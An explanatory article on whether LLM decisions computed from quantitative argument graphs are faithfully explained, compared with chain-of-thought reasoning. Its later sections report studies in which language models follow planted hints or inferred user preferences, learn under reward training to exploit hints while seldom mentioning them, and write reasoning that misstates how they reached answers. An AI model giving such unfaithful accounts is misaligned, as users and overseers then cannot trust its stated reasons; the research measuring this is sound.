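# Faithful explanation in AI decisions computed from argument graphs

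## How a decision is computed from an argument graph, and what "faithful" means

An argument graph is a set of arguments joined by links, each marked as an attack or a support, with a claim or a proposed decision at the root. In AI systems built around such graphs, a large language model writes arguments for and against the decision and scores each one. A fixed formula combines the links and scores into a single number, which is compared with a threshold to give the verdict. Many of the published systems check factual claims, including ArgLLM, which several later systems extend. The method also suits any other decision with arguments on both sides.

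The designers present the graph as a better explanation of the verdict than a chain of thought, the free text in which a language model reasons before it answers. They call the graph faithful, which they say the free text is not. To judge that claim, we need to know how the graph is used to compute the number behind the verdict, and what calling an explanation faithful implies.

### The graph

Rago's *A Little of That Human Touch* traces argument graphs back to P. M. Dung's 1995 frameworks, in which arguments could only attack one another. Later versions added support, and some also gave each argument a strength of its own. A framework with attacks, supports and strengths is called a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF.

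A QBAF has four components: a finite set of arguments, a set of attack links, a set of support links, and a function that gives every argument a base score between 0 and 1. No link can be both an attack and a support. The base score is an argument's strength before its attackers and supporters are counted, and the final strength is its strength afterwards. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) also requires the graph to be a tree, so that exactly one path leads from each argument to the root and there are no cycles.

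The root also has a base score, called the root score, which papers set differently. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) fixes it at 0.5 as a neutral start. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) tries both a neutral 0.5 and a score that a model gives the candidate answer after reading the original task.

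Han and colleagues divide the work of such systems into four stages: constructing the graph, assessing its arguments, applying the formula and reading off a decision. In a system of the ArgLLM type, the language model handles the first two stages and ordinary code does the rest. The model's part can be quite simple. *ArgLLM-App* (2026), an interactive version of ArgLLM, asks the model directly for base scores and builds graphs one or two layers deep, with a single supporter and a single attacker for each argument it develops. The model's part is more elaborate in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026), where it builds a tree for each available option and then translates plain-language descriptions of when each argument applies into formal conditions.

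### The formula

A gradual semantics is a rule that turns base scores and links into final strengths. Most of these systems use DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". Rago, Toni and colleagues devised it in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* (2016) to help people compare options in fields such as engineering design. DF-QuAD removes a discontinuity found in an earlier formula for the same graphs. Under that formula, an option with very strong attackers and no supporter could have a final strength of 0, then jump to a fairly high value when someone added one weak supporter.

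To find the final strength of an argument, the formula first combines the strengths of its supporters into one number and those of its attackers into another, by the same rule:

combined strength = 1 − (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × … × (1 − vₙ)

Here v₁ to vₙ are the final strengths of the arguments on that side. A side with no arguments has strength 0, and a side with one argument has that argument's strength. Two supporting arguments at 0.5 combine to 0.75 and three to 0.875, because each one halves the remaining gap to 1. An argument with strength 1 brings its side to 1 by itself, so other arguments on that side make no difference.

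The formula then moves the argument up or down from its base score. Write b for the base score, s for the combined support and a for the combined attack:

if s ≥ a, final strength = b + (1 − b) × (s − a)

if a > s, final strength = b − b × (a − s)

Net support moves an argument's strength some fraction of the way from b to 1, and net attack moves it some fraction of the way from b to 0. When b is 0.5, both cases reduce to the same formula, 0.5 + 0.5 × (s − a), as Rago, Čyras and Toni proved in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*.

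Suppose a home-care AI assistant learns that its patient has been skipping medication and must decide whether to tell the doctor. The root of the graph is the proposal to tell, with a root score of 0.5. The language model writes one supporting argument, that telling protects the patient's health, and scores it 0.8. It also writes one attacking argument, that telling breaks a confidence, and scores it 0.6. No other arguments support or attack these two, so both keep their base scores. The difference between support and attack is 0.2, and the final strength of the root is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

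Turning 0.6 into a verdict requires a threshold. Han and colleagues count a claim as true when its final strength is at least 0.5, so under their rule the assistant tells the doctor. If the root starts with a score of 0.5, it meets this threshold exactly when combined support is at least as large as combined attack. The 2026 system of Freedman and colleagues has two thresholds and answers "uncertain" when the strength falls between them. With an upper threshold of 0.65, for example, such a system would answer "uncertain" in the medication case.

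The final strength also depends on the root score. A figure in the 2024 ArgLLM paper shows a claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works, with a supporter at 0.85, an attacker at 0.70 and a final strength of 0.75. With those two arguments and a root score of 0.5, DF-QuAD would give 0.575. The root score would have to be about 0.71 to reach 0.75.

A deeper graph requires repeating the calculation from the outermost arguments inward. Rago and colleagues give an example from building design in which every base score is 0.5. One option for controlling a room's ventilation is a central building management system. Two arguments support it: central control saves energy, and elderly occupants need simpler settings. Three arguments attack the point about elderly occupants: user controls are fairly simple anyway, elderly people who have difficulty will probably have carers, and the building's market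 is young professionals. Those three combine to 0.875, which lowers the score of the point about elderly occupants from 0.5 to about 0.06. The energy argument has no attackers and stays at 0.5. Together the two supporters come to about 0.53, which raises central control to about 0.77. The rival option, letting users set the ventilation themselves, has one supporter and one attacker of equal strength and stays at 0.5. (Rago and colleagues report these results for the older formula; DF-QuAD gives the same ones here.) The calculation shows that central control wins almost entirely because it saves energy.

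DF-QuAD is one of several gradual semantics, and the choice among them affects the results. As *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026) points out, under DF-QuAD a single attacker or supporter with a score near 1 almost determines an argument's final score, whatever its base score. An alternative, quadratic energy, adds up the strengths of the attackers and of the supporters separately, then shrinks the difference d between the two sums to d²/(1 + d²) before adjusting the base score. In the medication case, it gives 0.52 where DF-QuAD gives 0.6, but the verdict is the same.

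The two formulas can also lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the case against telling came as two arguments at 0.45 each instead of one at 0.6. DF-QuAD combines them to about 0.70, which is less than the 0.8 for telling, so the assistant tells the doctor. Quadratic energy adds them to 0.9, so the assistant narrowly decides not to. The designers pick the formula in advance, so the same graph always yields the same decision, but that decision can depend on which formula they picked.

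### Faithful, plausible, correct

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. Later work often uses this definition of faithfulness. An explanation can easily have one property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, reads the accompanying explanation, and takes it for the program's actual reasoning.

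An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly led to its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users do well because they trust the answers with better-looking highlights, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

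Whether a decision is correct is also separate from whether its explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that one should be able to explain a model's wrong predictions just as well as its right ones, and Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, separates explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works. Suppose the doctor in the medication case had already told the patient to stop taking the pills. Reporting the patient would then be a mistake, but the assistant would still have made the report because 0.8 exceeded 0.6, and an explanation giving those numbers would be faithful.

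*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that writers on hallucination call an output "faithful" when it sticks to what the user supplied, as a good summary sticks to its source. This sense of the word is unrelated to whether an explanation matches the process behind a decision.

It is hard to check whether an explanation matches a process that nobody can observe directly. Researchers use indirect tests instead, but these rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026). In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain what the tests should look for in chains of thought. On their account, a faithful explanation describes a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation, meaning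 a simplified picture that may drop detail but gets the important causes right. They list four conditions.

Causal relevance requires each stated step to affect the model's answer. If replacing a step with its logical negation leaves the answer unchanged, the step does not belong in the explanation.

Causal dependence requires the conclusion to rest on the stated reasoning and not on something else. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model asked to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The answer is 30 cm, but the question includes a false hint that the sides add up to 32. The model may apply the Pythagorean theorem correctly, copy 32 into the last line, and never mention the hint. Nearly all of the written derivation would then be correct, but the model's answer would come from the hint rather than the derivation.

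Completeness requires the explanation to disclose every factor that was causally critical to the decision. If a home-care assistant's explanation cited only health and confidentiality, but its decision also depended critically on the patient's age, the explanation would be incomplete. Barez and colleagues do not apply this condition too strictly. They say an explanation need not map one-to-one onto the model's internal computation, and one with gaps can still be informative if its steps are causally relevant and the conclusion depends on them.

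Soundness requires the reasoning to meet the standards that apply to it, such as logic or the law. Barez and colleagues call this "not a strict requirement", because a model can itself reason badly. Yet they also describe all four conditions as jointly necessary, which seems inconsistent. If soundness were necessary, no explanation of bad reasoning could be faithful, a conclusion that Jacovi and Goldberg rule out. It is more workable to treat soundness as a desirable property of the model's reasoning, and to use relevance, dependence and a tolerant version of completeness to judge whether the explanation reports that reasoning truly.

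### Explanations after the decision and explanations the decision comes from

Many explanations of AI decisions come from a second model, built afterwards to explain the first. Rudin argues that these explanations must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would be the original model. They can mislead even when the two models' predictions match. For example, a program may forecast reoffending from age and criminal record without ever using race. Because race correlates with both, a second model could reproduce most of the program's forecasts with a rule about race. A defendant who read that rule would be misled about how the program worked. Rudin recommends using models simple enough to serve as their own explanations.

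A different remedy is to split the system in two and make the explanation the only thing that passes between the halves. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) does this for programs that sort texts into categories. One component selects a snippet of the text, and a separate classifier receives only that snippet, so its decision must be based on those words. This guarantee is limited, because the classifier can be arbitrarily complicated and the snippet does not show how the classifier used the words.

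*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) makes the second half checkable as well. A language model translates a question into a short program with comments, and a standard interpreter runs the program to get the answer. If the question is how many cars are in a car park that held three before two more arrived, the model writes lines that set one quantity to 3 and another to 2 and add them, and the interpreter returns 5. A reader can check both the inputs and the calculation. Lyu and colleagues do not claim that the model's writing of the program is interpretable.

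A QBAF with a fixed formula has the same design, with arguments and scores in place of program lines. The design matters more than the graph, since graphs can also be used without it. Rago describes work that extracts argument graphs from neural networks and recommender systems already in use. Those graphs are after-the-fact explanations, so their faithfulness has to be measured. Han and colleagues also test a set-up in which a language model receives the complete graph, including the scores, and then makes the decision itself. That graph exists before the decision, but no fixed rule ties the decision to it. A chain of thought is similar, since the model writes it before answering but may or may not rely on it, and experiments have found both.

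In the terms of the 2026 paper by Freedman and colleagues, the designers hold that the graph is a faithful explanation by construction, because the system computes its verdict from the displayed arguments and scores by a fixed rule. Critics hold that the language model really makes the decision when it writes the arguments and assigns the scores, and that the graph does not explain this step.

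## The case that the graph is a faithful explanation

The designers' case is easiest to follow in ArgLLM, which Freedman and colleagues built to judge whether claims are true.

### From claim to verdict in ArgLLM

ArgLLM first prompts a language model for one argument in favour of a claim and one against it. For the claim that drinking milk is a good idea when you have a cough, Freedman and colleagues give the supporting argument that milk is a traditional remedy and the opposing argument that no scientific study has confirmed the benefit. They ask for arguments instead of a chain of steps partly because a claim like this does not break down naturally into smaller problems. They instruct the model to give a single short argument about the truth of the claim, or to answer "N/A" if it has no valid and convincing one. To build a deeper graph, the program repeats the process for each argument,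 which expands the graph from three arguments, counting the claim, to seven.

A separate prompt then produces the base scores. The model, cast as an analyst, rates its confidence from 0% to 100% that an argument makes a compelling case for or against the statement it addresses. The prompt instructs the model to consider both how relevant the argument is to that statement and whether the argument is true, and to prefer moderate figures when in doubt. The claim's base score is either fixed at 0.5 or comes from a similar prompt, in which the model rates its confidence that the claim is true. Freedman and colleagues chose their prompts after testing nine pairings on 400 claims, and found that accuracy varied a good deal with the wording.

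The program then applies DF-QuAD and labels the claim true if its final strength is above 0.5 and false otherwise. Freedman and colleagues chose 0.5 because it suits true-or-false questions, and did not tune it. Suppose the model gives the traditional-remedy argument 0.4 and the missing-studies argument 0.7. If the claim starts at 0.5, its final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.7) = 0.35, so ArgLLM labels it false. The user receives the verdict and the graph. In their tests ArgLLM was roughly as accurate as chain of thought, so the argument for using it depends mostly on the explanation.

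### An explanation that is also the calculation

Freedman and colleagues take their main argument from Rudin, who wrote that interpretable models "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes". They apply this argument to QBAFs, which they compare with decision trees. A bank's decision tree might refuse a loan to anyone who earns under £20,000 and has missed a payment. The bank can give a rejected applicant those same two tests as its explanation, so the explanation can't differ from the procedure. Similarly, the formula in a QBAF uses only the graph's scores and links, so a user who has them all has everything that the formula used.

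A chain of thought offers no such assurance. For their comparison, Freedman and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning, then gave it that reasoning in a new prompt and asked for "true" or "false". No rule determined how the answer followed from the text. They were also dissatisfied with Entailer, an earlier system that uses an additional trained model to measure whether the reasoning steps entail the answer, because that model is opaque too.

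For the step from graph to verdict, a QBAF does very well on the conditions that Barez and colleagues set for faithful explanation. Once the graph is complete, the verdict depends only on the displayed scores and links. Anyone with a calculator can check the verdict and work out what verdict a different score would have produced. Two of ArgLLM's designers, Adam Dejl and Francesca Toni, have since repeated the claim of faithfulness in *ArgLLM-App* and in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*.

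The guarantee applies only once the graph exists. Freedman and colleagues ran their models with random sampling, so a second run on the milk claim could change the arguments, the scores and the verdict, though each verdict would still follow from its own graph.

The formula also doesn't use the arguments' wording. If someone replaced the sentence about traditional remedies with an unrelated one and left its score at 0.4, the claim would still finish at 0.35. The wording matters only earlier, when the language model reads each argument and scores it. The designers consider this acceptable because a user can read each sentence beside its score and object to either.

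### What an edit to the graph can do

The other half of the designers' case rests on such objections. The designers call a system contestable if people can correct its output by disputing its reasoning, and they define two properties that a formula should have to allow this.

Both properties depend on whether an argument helps or hurts the root. An argument is "pro" if the path from it to the root has an even number of attack links, and "con" if the number is odd. In the medication case, someone might object to the confidentiality argument by saying that the patient had agreed to let the assistant report missed doses. This objection attacks an argument that attacks telling the doctor, so it is pro. If it scores 0.5, it lowers the confidentiality argument's score from 0.6 to 0.3 and raises the root's from 0.6 to 0.75.

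A formula has base score contestability if raising a pro argument's base score never lowers the root's final strength and raising a con argument's base score never increases it. It has argument relation contestability if adding a pro argument never lowers the root's final strength and adding a con argument never increases it.

Freedman and colleagues prove that DF-QuAD has both properties. Strengthening a supporter cannot weaken the argument it supports, and strengthening an attacker cannot strengthen the argument it attacks. The effect of a change therefore passes link by link toward the root, reversing direction at each attack. If the path contains an even number of attacks, the root's strength can only move in the same direction as the original change. The graph must be a tree, because a change that reached the root by two paths could raise its strength along one and lower it along the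 other. An argument with strength 0 has no effect in DF-QuAD, so adding an argument is equivalent to raising its score from 0 and needs almost no further proof.

A user who strengthens an objection can therefore be sure that the system will not become more confident as a result, which nobody arguing with a chatbot can be. But this guarantee is weaker than the introduction to the ArgLLM paper suggests. Freedman and colleagues write there that changing the graph "will have a measurable effect on the output", but they prove only that the root will not move the wrong way. It may not move at all, and if it does, it may not cross the threshold. For example, raising the confidentiality argument from 0.6 to 0.75 lowers the root from 0.6 to 0.525, and the assistant still tells the doctor.

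Quadratic energy does better. When every base score lies strictly between 0 and 1, it satisfies strict versions of both properties, which require the root's score to change. The paper's supplement defines these versions and gives a proof that makes an exception only for a root that has already reached 1, but this exception is too narrow. If a supporter has a base score of 1 and some support of its own, it cannot rise any further, so raising the score of the argument that supports it doesn't change the root, even if the root is well short of 1.

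A guaranteed movement can still be tiny under quadratic energy, which squares the difference between support and attack and so responds little when the two are close. With the health argument at 0.8, raising the confidentiality argument from 0.6 to 0.7 lowers the root's strength from about 0.52 to about 0.505. Under DF-QuAD, the same change lowers it from 0.6 to 0.55.

### Arguments that have no effect

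The gap between "never the wrong way" and "always some effect" matters for the explanation too, because an argument can appear in the graph without contributing to the verdict. Suppose the assistant's language model scores the health argument at 1 instead of 0.8. It also writes another supporting argument, that the doctor is about to renew the prescription and needs to know, and scores this one 0.7. The confidentiality argument stays at 0.6. DF-QuAD combines the support as follows:

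combined support = 1 − (1 − 1) × (1 − 0.7) = 1

The root's final score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.7. Without the renewal argument, combined support is still 1, so the root's score is still 0.7. The result would be the same if the renewal argument scored 0.01 or 0.99, or if the graph contained ten more supporting arguments.

The problem grows gradually as scores approach 1. When a supporter's strength changes, DF-QuAD multiplies the effect by one minus the strength of each other supporter. With the health argument at 0.95, the renewal argument would have a twentieth of the effect it would have alone. Attackers work the same way. In one of the ArgLLM paper's examples, the model scores an attacker at 0.9, which would leave any attacker beside it with a tenth of its usual effect. Quadratic energy adds strengths, so it does not create idle arguments in this way. In the case above, it puts the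 root at about 0.77 with the renewal argument and 0.57 without it.

By the standard of causal relevance, the renewal argument does not belong in an explanation of why the assistant told the doctor. A user who knows the formula can work this out from the scores, but someone who reads the graph as a list of reasons would wrongly think that the assistant acted partly because of the prescription. The full explanation is therefore the graph together with the formula, and designers who show users only the boxes and arrows leave part of it out. The renewal argument does act as a backup if the user strikes out the health argument. The root's score then falls only to 0.55, and the assistant still tells the doctor.

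### Finding the argument that decided

*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for identifying which arguments affect a decision and which don't. Several language-model "experts" each propose an answer to a question and argue about the proposals. Each proposed answer becomes the root of its own tree, a coordinating model assigns the base scores, and the system selects the answer with the highest final strength. It discards arguments that closely resemble ones already in the graph, partly because near-duplicates push strengths towards their limits and make it harder to tell what any one argument contributed.

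Jin and colleagues treat each tree as a structural causal model, a set of variables with a rule for how each one depends on others. The variables are the strengths of the arguments, and the rule is the gradual semantics. To test an argument, the program deletes the link from it to the argument above, which also cuts off everything beneath it, and recalculates the root's strength. The argument's impact is the root's original strength minus its new strength, so it is positive if the argument was raising the root's strength and negative if it was lowering it. The program then reports which argument directly below the root had the most impact, which argument anywhere in the tree did, and which chain from an argument with nothing beneath it up to the root was the most decisive.

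In the building-design example, central control of the ventilation finished at about 0.77, supported by one argument about saving energy and another about elderly occupants. Deleting the energy argument lowers central control to about 0.53, an impact of 0.23, while deleting the argument about elderly occupants lowers it only to 0.75, an impact of 0.016. The energy argument has fifteen times the impact, yet central control would still win without it because the rival option stands at 0.5. An argument can therefore account for most of a winning margin without being necessary for the win, and a user who asks "what decided this?" may need to know both how much an argument contributed and whether the option would have won without it.

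Deleting one link at a time can also miss arguments that together decide the outcome. Suppose the health and renewal arguments both score 1. If only one is deleted, the other keeps combined support at 1, so each has an impact of zero. But deleting both lowers the root from 0.7 to 0.2, and the assistant stays quiet. Jin and colleagues list richer kinds of edit as future work.

The impacts are meant to measure only influence within the explicit decision mechanism. The calculation gives the strength that the formula would have returned without a given argument. If the experts had never read that argument, they might have written different rebuttals or proposed other answers, and finding the resulting strength would require running the discussion again.

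One part of ARGORA makes the verdict depend less closely on the arguments. The coordinating model also acts as a judge. It reads the proposed answers and a condensed transcript, but not the graph or its scores, and states its confidence in each answer. If the judge prefers an answer other than the graph's winner, and its confidence in that answer exceeds the graph-based confidence in the winner by a set margin, the program looks for a single link whose deletion would make the judge's choice win. It deletes that link if the gain in agreement with the judge outweighs the disturbance to the strengths in the graph.

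The verdict after such an override still follows by formula from a graph, but the program edited that graph to fit an opinion that the graph does not explain. ARGORA records its overrides, so a reader can see where this happened. The overrides let an unexplained judgement back into the decision for little benefit, since under DF-QuAD they changed accuracy by half a percentage point or less on each of seven benchmarks.

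### Summaries of large graphs

A person can check three arguments by hand, but graphs grow quickly. *ArgLLM-App* allows up to four supporters and four attackers for each argument, so a graph of depth two can have 1 + 8 + 64 = 73 arguments. The app limits depth to two to avoid overloading users. For large graphs, Freedman and colleagues suggest giving users a summary of the most significant arguments to check.

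*Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to explain a decision computed from an argument graph. A gradient-based attribution measures how fast the root's strength changes when an argument's base score changes slightly. A Shapley-based attribution measures each link's contribution to the root's strength by adding the links to the graph in every possible order and averaging the change each one makes when it is added. A counterfactual explanation looks for changes to the base scores that would reverse the decision.

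These methods can give different results for the same graph. The table shows three measures for the medication case in which the root starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.7.

| Argument | Base score | Impact when deleted | Gradient | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling protects the patient's health | 1.0 | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.325 |
| The doctor is about to renew the prescription | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | +0.175 |
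| Telling breaks a confidence | 0.6 | −0.30 | −0.50 | −0.300 |

The confidentiality argument matters most by deletion and by gradient, and the renewal argument has no effect by either measure. By Shapley value, the health argument matters most, and the renewal argument gets more than half as much credit, because in half of the possible orders it is added before the health argument and has some effect. All of these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Deletion measures the effect of removing one argument and keeping the rest, the gradient measures the effect of a small correction to a score, and the Shapley value divides the total movement from 0.5 to 0.7 among the arguments.

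A counterfactual summary describes how the scores would have had to differ for the decision to change. If the assistant tells the doctor whenever the root is at least 0.5, and the root's starting score stays at 0.5, changing the score of one of the three arguments could not reverse its decision. Removing the health argument leaves the root at 0.55, and raising the confidentiality argument to 1 leaves it at exactly 0.5. In the simpler case from earlier, with scores of 0.8 and 0.6, the assistant would have kept quiet if the health argument had scored below 0.6 or the confidentiality argument above 0.8. Most people would find that sentence more useful than the whole calculation.

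A summary therefore keeps part of the guarantee. If a program calculates it exactly from the graph, it accurately describes the step from graph to verdict, provided the user knows what it measures. "Deleting the renewal argument had no effect" is a faithful statement, while "the renewal argument was unimportant" is an interpretation that the Shapley value would contradict. But the summary is incomplete, so a user who sees only the top three of 73 arguments cannot recompute the verdict and has to trust the program that chose them.

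Shapley values for the links may also be inexact. A graph with 72 links has about 4.7 × 10²¹ possible subsets of links, so calculating the values directly from the definition would take far too long, and a program might have to estimate them by sampling. Readers can still check the full graph, whereas a summary of a neural network gives them nothing comparable to check.

### Graphs without the guarantee

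The same tools can also work in reverse. Yin and colleagues attach a weight to each link and use gradients to adjust the weights until the root reaches a strength that someone has set in advance. They intend this to let people align a system with their preferences. The adjusted graph does yield its verdict by formula, but the program chose the weights to produce a verdict that a person had already picked.

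*ARGUS* (Xiao and Li, 2026) also works towards a chosen result. It arranges the reasons that a language model gives for its answer as a graph of the kind Dung proposed, in which each argument is accepted or rejected instead of scored. A program checks which arguments are accepted. When new evidence makes the explanation inconsistent, the program finds the edits that restore the desired status of a target argument while changing the graph as little as possible.

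Suppose a home-care assistant has told the doctor about the missed pills and explains that it did so for the patient's health. Then it turns out that the doctor had ordered the patient to stop taking them. This attacks the health argument, and the decision to tell loses its support. The program might repair the graph by adding the argument that the doctor would want to know the order had been followed, so that the graph accepts the decision again. The repaired graph might be a good justification, but it could not be the reason the assistant told the doctor, because the program added the argument afterward.

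An answer depends on a graph only if the system takes the answer from the graph, as ArgLLM does. Arranging an explanation as a graph and repairing it is not enough. Xiao and Li report that ARGUS improves faithfulness by a relative 10.3% over the best competing argumentation method on two standard sets of questions and claims. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree that has to be measured. When a system computes its verdict from a graph by a fixed formula, there is no degree of faithfulness to measure in that step.

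*Latent Debate* (2025) represents agreements and disagreements inside a language model as a debate, and uses them to build a simple, transparent model that approximates the language model's predictions. The simple model does not make the decisions, so Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another applies. But the method tries to explain what happens inside the language model, which ArgLLM leaves unexplained.

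## How far free-text reasoning fails as an explanation

The designers compare argument graphs with chains of thought, so their case also depends on how badly a chain of thought does as an explanation. A language model that reasons in writing has that reasoning in its context when it produces the answer. The reasoning may well determine the answer, but the model's training does not guarantee that it will.

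### Why the answer need not follow from the text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each from all the text before it. When it predicts the answer, that text includes both the question and the reasoning. Training rewards the model for predicting the right token, whichever part of the text it used. If the reasoning in the training data is correct, the model can predict the same answer from the last written step or from the question alone, so training rewards both methods equally.

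Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied unfaithful reasoning in very small models trained from scratch. The task was arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers start again from 0 after 96. A line of training data might read 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. To find out how a trained model reached its answer, they replaced the 18 in the middle step with a random number. If the 18 becomes 30, a model that relies on the written step answers 11, while one that relies on the question still answers 96.

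Models trained on clean data relied on the middle step they wrote. Wang and colleagues think this is because training favours simpler rules, and answering from the written step takes one operation, while answering from the question takes two. They then corrupted a share of the middle steps in the training data. The models kept using the step they wrote until the corrupted share passed a certain level. Beyond that level, they still wrote the step every time but worked from the question, and changing the step hardly affected their answers.

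These models have three layers and do one kind of sum, so the threshold doesn't carry over to a commercial chatbot. But the experiment shows that ordinary next-word training can produce either behaviour, and that a reader may not be able to tell which.

### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test large models by planting a hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) asked each model a multiple-choice question, first without a hint and then with one pointing to a wrong option. If the model switched to that option, Young inferred that the hint had changed its answer and checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. In different hints, Young attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor, the model's own choice in an earlier conversation, or a stolen answer key.

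Young tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint. The models switched to an answer suggested by a written hint 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size.

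How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, the professor in 53.9%, and their own supposed earlier answer in 35.5%. This order is unfortunate for anyone using these explanations, because relatives and doctors will often tell a home-care assistant what they think, while few people will put a stolen answer key in its instructions.

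A user may also see less than the judge did, because many products show only the model's final reply and not the longer reasoning that precedes it. A rough keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this suppression, which seems too strong, since the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer and a short reply would naturally omit the hint. Still, someone who read only a reply that omitted the hint would not have learned why the answer changed.

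Hints in real use are seldom so obvious. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on 5,000 prompts that revealed something about the user's preferences. In one scenario, a county board votes on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model can find out whether the user is liberal or conservative. The information appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output. Some prompts summarized the preference plainly, while others required the model to infer it from raw material such as emails and browsing history.

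When an answer matched the user's preference, Gema and colleagues checked whether the model's reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer, not just a passing mention of the preference. All 15 models included such a decision less often when the information came through a tool than when it came in a user message. They also included it less often when they had to infer the preference. The difference between user messages and tools was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

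Some of these silent matches may be coincidences. Each scenario appeared with both sides as the user's preference, so an answer that ignored the user could still agree with them. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem, but could not remove it, by counting only cases where the model took no firm position without the information. The pattern is still worrying because a working assistant gets much of what it knows through tools. If the home-care assistant read in an old email that its patient hates being reported, chose not to report for that reason, and wrote only about the patient's health, its written reasoning would leave out the consideration that mattered most.

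Asking for better explanations helped unevenly. Gema and colleagues instructed the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and state how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap in openness between tools and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the models became less open about user messages. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning did not reliably close the gap either.

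Commercial models have done worse in medicine. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave the wrong answer suggested by a hint in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its cases, and the other two almost never did.

### The experiments behind the method

The idea of planting an influence goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). As Barez and colleagues describe it, Turpin's team reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern and chose that letter even when it was wrong, which lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. Their explanations never included the ordering as a reason, only the merits of the chosen option.

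In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) changed the reasoning itself, either by cutting it short and making the model answer early or by inserting a mistake and letting the model continue. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the missing or altered text. They found that how much the answer depended on the text varied greatly from task to task.

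By 2025 companies were training models to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues tested two of these models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Chen and colleagues also studied training that rewarded models for exploiting a hint. The models learned to do so but mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Rewarding good answers therefore doesn't ensure honest reasoning, for much the same reason that next-word training doesn't.

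Mismatches also occur when researchers haven't planted anything to cause them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025), as summarised by Barez and colleagues, documents silent corrections, in which a model fixes an error without saying so. For example, a model finding the perimeter of a triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12 might calculate the longest side as 16, then use the correct length, 13, a few lines later. The written steps lead to 33, but the model answers 30. On hard competition problems, models sometimes made a nonsensical leap and still reached the correct solution.

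These experiments infer what a model did from its text. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) instead traced the computation inside Claude models and found cases where the written account was false. Given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4, a model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4. Internally, it had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value led to 4. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by a kind of lookup for sums of about that size, but described its method as column addition with carrying. This evidence is much stronger than an omission from the text, but it takes a lot of work to obtain and covers only a few examples.

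### How much the numbers depend on the measurement

Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 and found that it acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, nearly double the rate Chen and colleagues reported. Young offers three explanations: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and the judge counted more kinds of statements as acknowledgement.

The choice of judge can greatly affect the measured rate of faithfulness. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) argues that faithfulness, as these studies measure it, is not an objective property of a model. In *Lie to Me*, a second method scored the same 10,276 cases by searching the reasoning for telltale phrases and sending the rest to a panel of three models. It gave an overall rate of 82.6%, compared with 69.7% from the single judge. For the professor hint, the rates were 97.3% and 53.9%, respectively.

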